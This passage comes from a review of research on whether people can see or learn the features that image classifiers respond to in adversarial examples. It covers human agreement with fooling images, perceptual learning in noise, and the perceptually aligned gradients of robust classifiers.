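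They also proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will tend to find that an attack's images resemble the target class if the attack makes visible changes, the images also fool other systems, and the system under attack recognises ordinary pictures about as well as people do. If this is true, it would help training, because the attacks most likely to work in the real world would also be the easiest to learn.

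### How much agreement there was

The Bristol psychologists re-examined these data and found that the headline figures were a poor measure of how often people and networks agreed. The problem is clearest in the experiment with 48 labels. Each participant judged 48 images, and someone guessing at random would match the network on one of them on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched the network on two or more images as agreeing with it, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this method, 88% of participants agreed with the network.

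Dujmović and colleagues calculated how often participants would match the network if they guessed blindfolded. About 37% would match it on exactly one image and about 26% on two or more. Counting half of the first group and all of the second, 45% of the blindfolded participants would be classed as agreeing with the network. The real participants did far better than that, but they matched the network on an average of only 4.9 of 48 images, or 10%. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half the images.

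A large majority of participants can score above chance even when agreement is weak. Suppose 4 of the 48 images plainly resemble their labels and everyone gets those right, but the other 44 mean nothing to anybody. Guessing on the 44 adds about 0.9 correct matches on average, which brings the average score to 4.9, the same as in the real experiment. Every participant would score above chance, although more than nine tenths of the images were unreadable.

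The real data showed a similar but weaker pattern. An image labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence, and people mostly agreed with the network. Other images had a feature that fitted both the network's label and several others, such as the repeated rectangles in the one labelled "computer keyboard". Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images, and for about three quarters of the images, people's most common choice was not the network's label. But Zhou and Firestone reported that the network's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10% by chance. People were picking up something in the images, though usually not enough to settle on one label.

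The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* independently reanalyzed the data with a stricter rule. It counted a participant as above chance only if their score was too high to attribute to luck, using a 95% or 99% confidence interval. The table shows the two counts alongside the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

| Images and options | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance, original count | Participants above chance, stricter count |
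|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 81.2% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 31.3% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 47.4% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | not given |
| Static-like images: pick one of eight | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 8.4% |
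| Altered digits: nine digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 15.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch: two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | not given |
| Textured 3D objects: two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 16.3% |

The stricter count also has a weakness, because it depends on how many trials each person completed. The test with static-like images had only eight trials, and a participant needed at least five matches to pass, so the 8.4% figure reflects the length of the test more than it reflects the participants. Average agreement is the fairest of the three measures, and it shows a real effect that varies greatly between sets of images.

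Some of the higher scores also have simple explanations. According to the blog post, the altered patches in the photographs often contain what looks like a tiny picture of the target, such as a milk can, which the researchers who devised the attack had also noticed. For the digits, participants repeatedly answered "8", regardless of the network's label.

### Different labels, different images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments, each with about 200 people. The first tested their suspicion that participants were guessing from superficial cues.

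One experiment used ten of the fooling images and offered participants four labels for each, so chance was 25%. One image has a bright orange curve, and the network classifies it as "volcano". One group chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while the other chose between "volcano" and "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which might also fit an orange curve. Agreement with the network averaged 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with the competing ones. The network's options included all of these labels and hundreds more, and it assigned over 99% confidence to its answer.

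The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. Each category had five fooling images, which the network classified with equal confidence. The researchers asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category, such as a penguin, and then tested new participants on the images chosen. The new participants agreed with the network far more often than chance for the images judged most like their category, and significantly less often than chance for those judged least like it. Recognizing one "penguin" therefore did not mean a person understood in general what the network classifies as a penguin.

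In another experiment, people chose from ten labels, so guessing would produce 10% agreement with the network. They agreed with it on 26% of the images made to fool classifiers of everyday objects. Agreement was close to chance for images made to fool a classifier of handwritten digits, and exactly at chance for the noisier kind of digit image. Results can also vary widely within a single set of images. In the earlier conference paper *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), 59% of participants agreed with the network on one picture of an everyday object and 5% on another. People's confidence in their answers was far below the network's 99.6%.

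The researchers also made their own static-like images from random pixels, which a network labelled with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these alongside real photographs of the target category and had to say which of the three contained the object. They scored at chance, one in three, and did no better on any single image. People had scored above chance on Zhou and Firestone's eight static-like images, but those had a faint shape near the centre that people could compare with a robin or a centipede. People seem to get no useful information from static without such a shape.

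The last experiment comes close to testing the knowable noise conjecture. It used 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People did well when the alternatives were random, but scored slightly below chance when they shared visible features with the image. Any two networks agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on only about 10%.

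The experiment's design made that below-chance score more likely. To find competing labels, the researchers first asked 20 people what each image looked like and used the answers as a guide. Participants then chose between the network's label and labels close to those answers, so they unsurprisingly preferred the latter. The result shows that an image can fool nearly every network and still look more like something else to people. It does not show that people get nothing from the network's features, and even in the volcano experiment they scored slightly above chance.

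Zhou and Firestone do not appear to have published a separate reply, although Firestone was one of the reviewers when the journal *eLife* considered Dujmović and colleagues' paper. They had already addressed part of the criticism in their original article, where they explained that they counted participants because average accuracy also depends on attention and motivation, and that they used the network's second choice to provide a harder alternative. Dujmović and colleagues answer that a network which is 99% sure of "bagel" gives hardly any weight to its second choice, so "pretzel" need not be the alternative people find most tempting. Firestone argued in 2020 that people and machines may know similar things but differ in how well a given test lets them show it. This argument applies to some of the experiments, but it does not easily explain the collapse with competing labels, because people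 had the same pictures and as much time as before.

### A change of two grey levels

Fooling images and the perturbations in the 2018 experiment are easy to see. Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to know whether people respond to the much fainter changes that made adversarial examples famous. This is hard to test by asking people what they see, because they will still call a faintly altered image of an omelette an omelette.

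The researchers showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, and asked a question unrelated to its content, such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Since both versions contained the same omelette, only the perturbations could make one look more cat-like than the other. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 256, and nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments.

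The experiments differ in what they compare, and each makes up for a weakness in another.

- In one, the photograph showed a cat and the two versions made networks more or less confident that it was a cat. The question is natural, but people might simply prefer the sharper picture.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The two changes have equal strength, though one may still look more distorted once it is part of the picture.
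- In the last, one version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials the question was which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

The cat-and-truck design controls best for image degradation. If the cat version were blurrier and people always picked the blurrier picture, they would agree with the networks when asked about cats and disagree when asked about trucks, averaging 50% agreement. To score above 50% over both questions, they have to respond to the direction of the perturbation. Participants in this experiment did score above 50%, with a bias of between 5 and 7 percentage points averaged over the four budgets. The bias grew with the budget.

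At the smallest budget, people chose in the perturbation's direction on 52% of trials. A neural network that the attackers had not used to build the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The human effect was small (Cohen's d of 0.18) but statistically reliable, and an effect of about the same size appeared at that budget in the other two experiments.

Sensitivity, or d-prime, gives a better idea of the gap between people and the network. When an observer chooses between two pictures, d-prime is √2 × z(share correct). It is 1.414 × 0.050 ≈ 0.07 for people and 1.414 × 1.05 ≈ 1.48 for the network, about twenty times as much. An experimenter would need about 5,000 trials from one person to have a good chance of distinguishing someone who is right 52% of the time from someone who is guessing, so the effect shows up only because hundreds of people contributed.

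Further checks make it unlikely that a few odd pictures produced the result. The bias was spread across the images in roughly a bell curve, unlike the lopsided agreement on the fooling images. It was no stronger for perturbations that stood out, such as a texture added to a clear sky. People also rarely misnamed the object in a single altered picture, even at 16 levels, so the changes had not made it look like a different object.

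The researchers computed the study's perturbations against six networks and required them to work after rotation, resizing and shifting, because online participants would sit at different distances from different screens. Perturbations that meet these requirements probably contain broader structure than those computed for a single network. The study therefore shows that the eye can pass on a useful signal from changes of two grey levels, but it provides little evidence about the faint, noise-like perturbations of a typical attack.

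The last experiment was also easier because each pair of categories combined an animal with an object: cat and truck, dog and bottle, sheep and chair, elephant and clock. A person might do slightly better than chance by sensing that one version had rounder or furrier detail, the sort of broad cue that Dujmović and colleagues found people using. Telling a perturbation towards a cat from one towards a dog would have been harder.

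Veerabadran and colleagues found signs that people respond to edges. In their comparison of two kinds of network, people preferred perturbations from the kind that relies somewhat more on shape, by about 10 to 13 percentage points. These perturbations contained more edge-like structure, and the preference tended to be stronger when the difference in edges was bigger, although the correlation was weak (0.16). Untrained people may therefore respond to the most shape-like part of what the networks use and miss the rest.

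### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-level experiment independently, but newer work bears on the same question. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images made to lie on the border between two of a network's categories, which the researchers used to steer people's choices. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes perturbations large enough to turn a picture into coloured noise while the network still labels it correctly. A pilot with five people suggests that human accuracy on these images falls well below the network's.

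*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest new test. The researchers used a picture generator to make 1,008 images to which two robust classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Robust classifiers usually match human judgement better than ordinary ones do. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

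On every image, exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whatever the participant picks. The results for the four classifiers therefore had to average about 50%, which makes them look worse than they are. The experiment also showed that none of the four agreed with people noticeably more often than the others, and that people agreed well with one another. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between one participant and another. People and robust classifiers therefore often agree, but they still differ on many pictures that people find easy to classify.

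Noticing that a picture has been altered is a separate matter. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) includes a small test of this, using perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers compared original and altered photographs and said which was altered, or that the two were the same. They were right 88.3% of the time with changes of up to 16 levels and 35% with changes of up to 4, which the paper treats as chance for three options. But "the same" was never correct, so volunteers who saw no difference and said so were marked wrong. Some may therefore have noticed something even at 4 levels.

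### What practice would have to build on

Zhou and Firestone measured how well people predict a classifier's label, and Dujmović and colleagues measured much the same ability with harder options. The other two studies came closer to measuring what people see. Elsayed and colleagues asked people what a briefly shown picture contained, and Veerabadran and colleagues asked them which of two pictures looked more like a cat. The answers show that the perturbations influenced people, but not that anyone saw a dog or a cat. No participant in these experiments had to use a classifier's pattern to sort unaltered images, which would be the most useful skill for a trained person to have.

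Human vision registers at least some of the signal, even at two grey levels, so the limits of the eye do not rule out learning to see perturbations of that kind. But people's initial sensitivity is very low. If practice doubled their sensitivity to the faintest perturbations, their score would rise from 52% to 54%. A tenfold increase would raise it to about 69%, still well short of the network's 85%.

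It is also unclear what training would improve. If people respond because a perturbation adds a trace of fur or a sharper outline, practice might teach them to pay more attention to cues they already know without helping them see the patterns they overlook. Fooling images give a learner far more to see, but as with the penguins, features learned from one image may be missing from the next, although the network gives both the same label.

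Only one of these experiments shows any sign of learning. Zhou and Firestone found that people matching the eight static-like images improved during the session, which is why they thought training might help. The trend line in the blog post's reanalysis rises from about 23% on the first trial to 35% on the eighth. But the same eight images were on the screen every time, so people could rule out those they had already used. This would help someone who recognised two or three of the images, since each correct match leaves fewer wrong images to choose from. Someone who was purely guessing would gain nothing, because a random pairing of eight labels with eight images is right one time in eight on every trial. The rise may therefore be due to elimination, with no change in what people could see.

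## Whether practice with feedback teaches people the features classifiers use

Zhou and Firestone did not tell participants whether their answers were right, whereas a classifier gets constant corrections during training. People get comparable feedback in two kinds of experiment. In category learning, they sort unfamiliar objects and find out after each answer whether they were right. In perceptual learning, they practise telling apart patterns that are hard to see. Neither kind has used adversarial perturbations, but both help to show which features people can learn from feedback and how far the skill carries over to new images.

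### Five invented categories

For *Feature blindness*, Malhotra and colleagues invented five categories of object, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Each picture showed 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, whose arrangement was the object's shape. Each category had its own shape. The number, size, colour and position of the patches varied from picture to picture, so people had to generalise.

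A feature other than shape also gave the category away. It differed between experiments:

- Patch location: every picture in a category had a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, where pictures from the other categories had none.
- Segment colour: one of the five segments always had the category's colour.
- Patch size: the average size of the patches depended on the category.
- Overall colour: all the patches in a picture had the same colour, which depended on the category.

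Participants saw a picture for one second, chose one of five categories and then learned the correct answer. Each experiment had 25 participants and 300 practice trials. After every 60 trials, participants took a test without feedback, which used four kinds of new picture. In the "Both" condition, shape and the other feature indicated the same category, as in practice. In "Conflict", the picture had the shape of one category and the other feature of another. In "Shape", only the shape was informative. In "Non-shape", the segments were scattered at random, so only the other feature was informative.

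The researchers scored Non-shape answers by the other feature and all the rest by shape. Guessing would give 20%. A learner's scores across the four conditions therefore reveal which feature they use:

| Feature the learner uses | Both | Conflict | Shape | Non-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| The other feature | high | low | low | high |
| Both features | high | medium | high | high |
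| Neither | low | low | low | low |

To find out how much a learner with no habits could get from the practice trials, the researchers built an ideal inference model. It counts how often each value of a feature appears in each category. If value k has appeared N_k times in a category, the model estimates its probability there as

P(k | category) = (N_k + 1) / Σ(N_v + 1)

where the sum covers every possible value v of that feature. The added 1 stops the model from treating a value it has not yet seen as impossible. Suppose that 60 pictures of one category have all had the same shape, out of five possible shapes. The model then gives that shape a probability of 61/65, or 0.94, in the category, and each of the other shapes 1/65. For a new picture, it multiplies the probabilities of all the features within each category and compares the five results. The model learned both features in every experiment,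 so 300 trials contained enough information to learn either.

The researchers also trained ResNet50, a standard network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, on 2,000 of the new pictures.

### What people learned and what they missed

People learned the categories well, averaging between 70% and 89% in the Both condition. When the other feature was patch location, segment colour or patch size, they relied on shape and scored between 20% and 24% in the Non-shape condition, no better than guessing. The network instead scored well in the Non-shape condition and at or below chance in Conflict, where it mostly followed the other feature.

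The researchers then made shape less reliable by scattering the segments in a fifth of the practice pictures. Shape predicted the category 80% of the time, while the other feature predicted it 100% of the time. The network came to rely almost entirely on the other feature, but people kept relying on shape and still scored only 18% to 24% in the Non-shape condition.

These results leave open whether people could have learned the other feature. Someone who went by shape and guessed on the scattered pictures would be right on about 84% of practice trials, so they would have little reason to look for a better feature. The tests between blocks showed no sign of anyone switching features. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that people kept using a feature as long as it worked well enough.

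This explanation does not apply to two follow-up experiments. In one, the segments were scattered in every picture, so shape was no help. Forty people, ten for each feature, did 500 practice trials and then 75 test trials. In the other, the researchers told 30 people which feature to look for and showed them examples with it highlighted. They also showed each picture for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus.

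| Feature that gave the category away | Test accuracy without shape | Result when people knew what to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Overall colour | 98.7% | not tested |
| Patch size | 52.4% | above chance |
| Segment colour | 21.5% | at chance |
| Patch location | 17.5% | at chance |

The groups were small, but the failures are clear. If just one person in ten had mastered the segment-colour rule and the other nine had guessed, the average score would have been about 28%.

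People learned two of the four non-shape features. They learned overall colour quickly, reaching 94% accuracy within 100 trials, and patch size more slowly. Overall colour was also the only feature that people relied on instead of shape. When both were fully reliable, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was less reliable, 7 relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour. Hardly anyone used both, although the ideal model did.

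All of these features were plainly visible, so poor eyesight cannot explain the failures. The pictures filled 90% of the screen's height, and the patches came in 20 easily distinguished colours. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch, then saw a different picture and clicked on the same position, typically missing by only a quarter of a patch's width. So people could see a patch, remember where it was and point to it, but they could not discover from feedback that it mattered. Even when they knew it mattered, they could not learn which patch went with which category.

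The comparison with the network is not entirely fair. The network went through its 2,000 pictures repeatedly until it made almost no errors on them, whereas people had a few hundred trials. The ideal model also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it a list of features to count. But participants in the last follow-up had roughly the same help and still failed.

People also have a lifelong habit of using shape. But when Malhotra and colleagues took a network with a similar bias toward shape and froze 49 of its 50 layers, so that it could only learn new ways to combine its existing features, it still switched to whichever feature predicted better.

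Part of the difference may lie in how networks learn. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, trained networks to separate red or blue horizontal rectangles from green or magenta vertical ones. Standard networks learned the colours, and were at chance on grey rectangles that differed only in orientation. Some networks classified by shape almost perfectly after training on grey rectangles alone, so they could use shape but didn't when colour was available. Jarvers and Neumann think this happens because a correction for one image also changes the network's outputs for similar images. Images with similar colours usually belong to the same class, so their corrections reinforce one another, which happens less with shape. People see one picture at a time and remember few of them, so the same feedback may well lead them to a different feature.

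*Feature blindness* therefore supports the limit view for patterns that a learner has to find among many visible details. It is weaker evidence about patterns that change the look of the whole image, since the two features people learned were of that kind. People with no medical training could learn signs of cancer in mammograms from feedback alone, perhaps because those signs also change the look of the whole image. A classifier's pattern might be learnable if it does the same, but adversarial perturbations are also very faint. Research on perceptual learning addresses whether practice can overcome that faintness.

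### Learning patterns hidden in noise

The closest laboratory equivalent to reading a faint perturbation is identifying a known pattern in visual noise. In *Signal but not noise changes with perceptual learning* (Gold, Bennett and Sekuler, 1999), people practiced identifying ten unfamiliar faces or ten blotchy textures. On each trial, one image appeared for half a second with visual noise added. The participant then picked it out from small, clear pictures of all ten and learned whether the answer was right. Each session had 775 trials, and people did six sessions with faces or four with textures over seven to ten days.

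Someone could improve at this task in two ways. Their own perception could become less variable, as if the brain added less noise to the image. Or they could make better use of the image, for example by attending to the parts where the ten faces differ most. The researchers separated the two with a simple model:

E = k(Nₑ + Nᵢ)

E is the pattern strength at which the person is right half the time, Nₑ is the noise on the screen, and Nᵢ is the noise inside the person. The constant k is smaller for people who make better use of the image. A fall in internal noise would help mainly when there was little noise on the screen, whereas a fall in k would help by the same proportion at every noise level. The results matched a fall in k.

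Another experiment showed people the same sequence of noisy images twice without telling them. An observer with no internal noise would give the same answers both times, so disagreements between the two runs measure a person's internal noise. Accuracy rose with practice, but people were no more consistent than before at any given level of accuracy, so they had improved by learning what to look for.

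Researchers measure how well someone uses the image by comparing them with an ideal observer. For this task, the ideal observer multiplies the noisy image, pixel by pixel, by a clean copy (a template) of each of the ten patterns, adds up the products and chooses the pattern with the highest total. A person's efficiency is the ideal observer's k divided by the person's k, which is roughly the share of the available information that the person uses. *Characterizing perceptual learning with external noise* (Gold, Sekuler and Bennett, 2004), a longer article that seems to include the same measurements, reported that efficiency rose more than fourfold for faces and two- to threefold for textures, but was still only about 1% to 2% by the end.

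Those figures come from just three people, one of them an author. In another experiment with a constant noise level, three of four new participants improved much more. The pattern strength they needed fell by factors of 8, 12.5 and 14.

This is good evidence that practice can greatly improve people's sensitivity to faint patterns. But participants saw clear versions of all ten patterns after every trial, so they always knew what they were looking for. Someone learning an ordinary classifier's patterns wouldn't have clear versions to study, since even a magnified perturbation usually looks like static.

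### Whether the skill carries over to new patterns

A trained observer would also have to deal with patterns they had not practised on. *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning* (Bennett, Hashemi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a similar texture task. In one experiment, 96 students each did between 21 and 840 practice trials with ten textures. A day later, half continued with the same textures and half switched to ten new ones.

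Everyone, including those who switched to new textures, did better on the second day than at the start of the first, so some of the learning was general. People who had practised more did better if they kept the same textures, but extra practice on the old textures made no reliable difference for those who switched. After about 100 practice trials, the group with familiar textures was already clearly ahead of the group with new ones. The effect of switching was about the same when the sessions were a week apart.

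Learning to notice that a pattern is present carries over to new patterns better than learning to identify which pattern it is. Hussain and Bennett (2020), in *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise*, asked people only whether a noisy image contained a texture. Half of them switched to new textures on the second day, but sensitivity (d-prime) rose in both groups. People also gave fewer false alarms, so they had not just become readier to answer "yes". Hussain and Bennett had expected people to learn something that all the textures shared, because they would be unable to rely on one particular feature when the textures were barely visible. The new textures had a lot in common with the old ones, since all consisted of blotches of about the same coarseness.

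If adversarial perturbations behave like these textures, learning to notice that an image has been altered might generalize better than learning to predict the classifier's false label.

Other research shows that learning sometimes carries over to images people haven't practised. In *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing* (2025), 16 people trained over ten sessions to tell Kanji characters apart. Afterwards, they were nearly as good with new characters as with the practised ones, and much better than before training. Kanji share many strokes, which may have helped.

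The form of practice also affects whether learning transfers. *Insights into perceptual learning* (Lu, 2026), a commentary, describes an analysis of more than 200,000 trials in which people judged a small pattern on a striped background. Those who always saw the pattern in one place did not transfer the skill to a new place, but those who saw it alternate between two places did, as did those whose practice included trials with no pattern. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* (2025) found that learning carried over more widely when the position of the stripes within a pattern varied during practice, but not when their contrast varied.

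He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in perceptual learning*, suggest that narrow learning may result from the training method and not from a fixed property of vision. According to *The curriculum effect in visual learning* (2026), there is no comprehensive theory of when a skill will transfer. For adversarial images, it is sensible to practise on many photographs and several attacks, though nobody knows whether that would be enough.

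### How much practice could gain in an ideal case

A simple calculation shows how much room there is for improvement. Suppose that an observer sees two grey images of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 50,176 pixels each. Both consist of random noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels. One also contains a known pattern that raises or lowers each pixel by 2 levels, and the observer has to say which. For the ideal observer,

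d′ = √(sum of squared changes) / noise = 2 × √50,176 / 20 = 22.4

The ideal observer would practically never be wrong, although the pattern is ten times weaker than the noise at every pixel. Efficiency is the square of the person's d-prime divided by the ideal one, so

d′ of the person = 22.4 × √efficiency

The table converts d-prime into the share of correct answers in a forced choice between two images.

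| Efficiency | d-prime | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.07 | 52% |
| 0.01% | 0.22 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 69% |
| 1% | 2.24 | 94% |

Gold and colleagues measured an efficiency of 1% for faces and textures. An observer who reached that efficiency would therefore do very well even with a change of two grey levels, so faintness alone does not, in principle, rule out learning.

How much people gain depends heavily on where they start. In the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people chose in the perturbation's direction 52% of the time at the smallest budget, which was also two grey levels. That score corresponds to an efficiency of 0.001% in the idealised task. A fourfold gain in efficiency would raise it to 54%, and a fourteenfold gain, the largest that Gold and colleagues found, would raise it to about 57%. People would have to become more than 400 times as efficient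 to match the network's 85.3%. The two tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide to how much people would have to improve.

Even this estimate overstates how well training would work, partly because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values and so do not provide independent evidence. As a crude illustration, suppose the background noise has one value throughout each block of 16 by 16 pixels. The image then contains 196 independent values instead of 50,176. If the pattern is also uniform within each block, the ideal d-prime falls from 22.4 to 1.4, and a person with 1% efficiency scores 54% instead of 94%.

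A finer pattern would be easier for the ideal observer to detect, because it could subtract neighbouring pixels to cancel out the background. A person can't do this by eye when the differences are only two grey levels, and the eye sees fine grain especially poorly. Depending on the pattern, a photograph can therefore hide the signal from everyone or leave it detectable only by a computer.

### Fixed and changing perturbations

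The calculation also assumes that the observer knows what pattern to look for. In most attacks, the perturbation differs from image to image, even when the false label is the same, because the attacker computes it from the slope of the loss at each image.

A person who learned one template from many examples could use only what the examples had in common. Suppose each new perturbation has a correlation of 0.1 with the best template. A perfect user of the template would then have a d-prime of 2.24 instead of 22.4, and someone with 1% efficiency would drop from 94% correct to 56%. If the correlation were zero, practice with the template would not help.

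Real perturbations have something in common. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reports that a network trained to detect one attack's perturbations also detected those of similar and weaker attacks. This task is more like noticing that an image has been altered than predicting its label. In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learned from perturbations to classify ordinary photographs, which shows that perturbations also share information about the target class. But a network can combine pixels in far more complicated ways than a single template can, so what the perturbations share need not be a picture that a person could hold in mind.

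A universal perturbation avoids this difficulty. It is one fixed pattern that changes a network's label for most photographs it is added to. A learner could practise on it hundreds of times, as people did with the ten textures, and research on perceptual learning gives good reason to expect improvement. But the skill might be of little use, because an attacker can compute a new universal perturbation and people's learning is often specific to the patterns they practised on.

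A fixed pattern may also mean nothing to the person who has learned it. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) extracted patterns for whole classes from a network trained on images that contained only non-robust features, and these patterns looked mostly like background noise. People might learn to recognise such a pattern and label it "cat", as they would learn an arbitrary symbol. They could then predict the classifier's label, but they would not see a cat or know anything new about cats.

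### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained people with feedback on small adversarial perturbations and then tested them on new images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether images had been perturbed by 1 to 8 grey levels. They first saw one clean and one perturbed example, which is closer to instruction than to training.

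The closest study, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), used mammograms. An image generator inserted signs of cancer into healthy scans and removed them from others. The changes caused a diagnostic classifier to misclassify 69% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging specialists tried to tell real scans from altered ones. They then studied 100 examples, each showing the real scan, the altered version and the difference between them side by side, and took another test with new images.

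| Reader (years of experience) | Altered scans caught, before → after | Real scans accepted, before → after | All scans correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

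Zhou and colleagues considered the education promising because some of the more experienced readers caught more altered scans. But average accuracy was about 64% both before and after, and only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 became more suspicious without getting better at telling altered scans from real ones. They caught many more altered scans but also rejected many more real ones, and their d-prime fell from about 0.41 to 0.36.

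This is weak evidence against training. There were only five readers and no untrained comparison group, and nobody told the readers during the session whether their judgements were right. The alterations also changed the visible anatomy rather than slightly perturbing every pixel.

A direct experiment could use images from the relabelling study. The researchers would take ordinary photographs and perturb each one towards one of two classes, chosen at random so that nothing else in the picture indicated the class. Participants would guess the class, receive feedback and then take a test on new photographs. Some would practise on perturbations computed separately for each photograph, and others on one fixed perturbation per class. A comparison group would do the same task with random feedback, to show how much people improve just from getting used to it.

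Such a study would have to be fairly large. It would need about 1,600 test answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 52% and 57% correct, and nearly 10,000 for a difference between 52% and 54%. With 100 test images per person, that is 16 people per group for the larger difference and about 100 for the smaller, or somewhat more if people differ widely in ability.

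## Whether robust classifiers have features that people can see

A perturbation computed for an ordinary classifier usually looks like static even when magnified, so it gives a learner little to study. Perturbations computed for a robust classifier often contain recognisable fur, beaks or eyes, and people respond strongly to them without practice. The size of the gap between what people and classifiers see therefore depends on how the classifier was trained.

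### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower the average loss L on images x with correct labels y. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

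The inner part attacks the current network, and the outer part is ordinary training on the results. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a deep network, so the training program approximates it.

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at the image, which lists how much the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
2. It moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
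3. If the total change now exceeds ε, it shrinks the change to fit the budget.
4. After several such steps, it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the correct label.

Mądry and colleagues started this attack from many random points around the same image and nearly always ended with a similar loss. This suggests that the approximation is good, although the attack could still miss a much worse perturbation.

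### Why the gradients show parts of objects

A linear classifier shows what this training does to the weights. Suppose that input i is on average ηᵢ above its midpoint in one category and ηᵢ below it in the other. A weight wᵢ of the right sign then adds |wᵢ|ηᵢ to the score for the correct answer. An attacker who can move every input by ε takes away ε|wᵢ|, which leaves

|wᵢ| × (ηᵢ − ε)

If ηᵢ is smaller than ε, the input does more harm than good under attack, so training pushes its weight towards zero. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in classifiers of handwritten 5s and 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to barely predictive pixels, while the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain level of predictiveness. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights, so once the weakly predictive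 pixels have dropped out, a picture of the gradient mostly shows where the two digits clearly differ.

Deep networks have a different gradient at every image, but Tsipras and colleagues found a similar contrast in them. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. When the researchers used a robust network's gradient to change an image far more than training had allowed, the image came to look like something from another category. The same procedure with an ordinary network produced a noisy version of the original.

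Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Natural images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and most directions lead off that surface into static. They prove that, for very small changes, a network is insensitive to those directions if and only if its gradient lies along the surface. Following such a gradient turns one plausible picture into another, for instance by lengthening a muzzle. They also found that when a network is made too robust, both its accuracy and its gradient's resemblance to meaningful features decline.

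The effect occurs with more than one training method. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports it with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier more stable by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of an image. Conversely, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) reports that training networks to have meaningful gradients made them more robust.

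### Perturbations that change people's answers

A gradient that looks meaningful to researchers might still have little effect on what other people report. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* with four versions of ResNet50. One was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially at total (l2) budgets of 1.0, 3.0 and 10.0.

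The researchers used each network to alter the same photographs, with a separate limit on the size of the changes that went up to 30 in the main comparisons. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. A change of 30 would be about 20 grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising objects.

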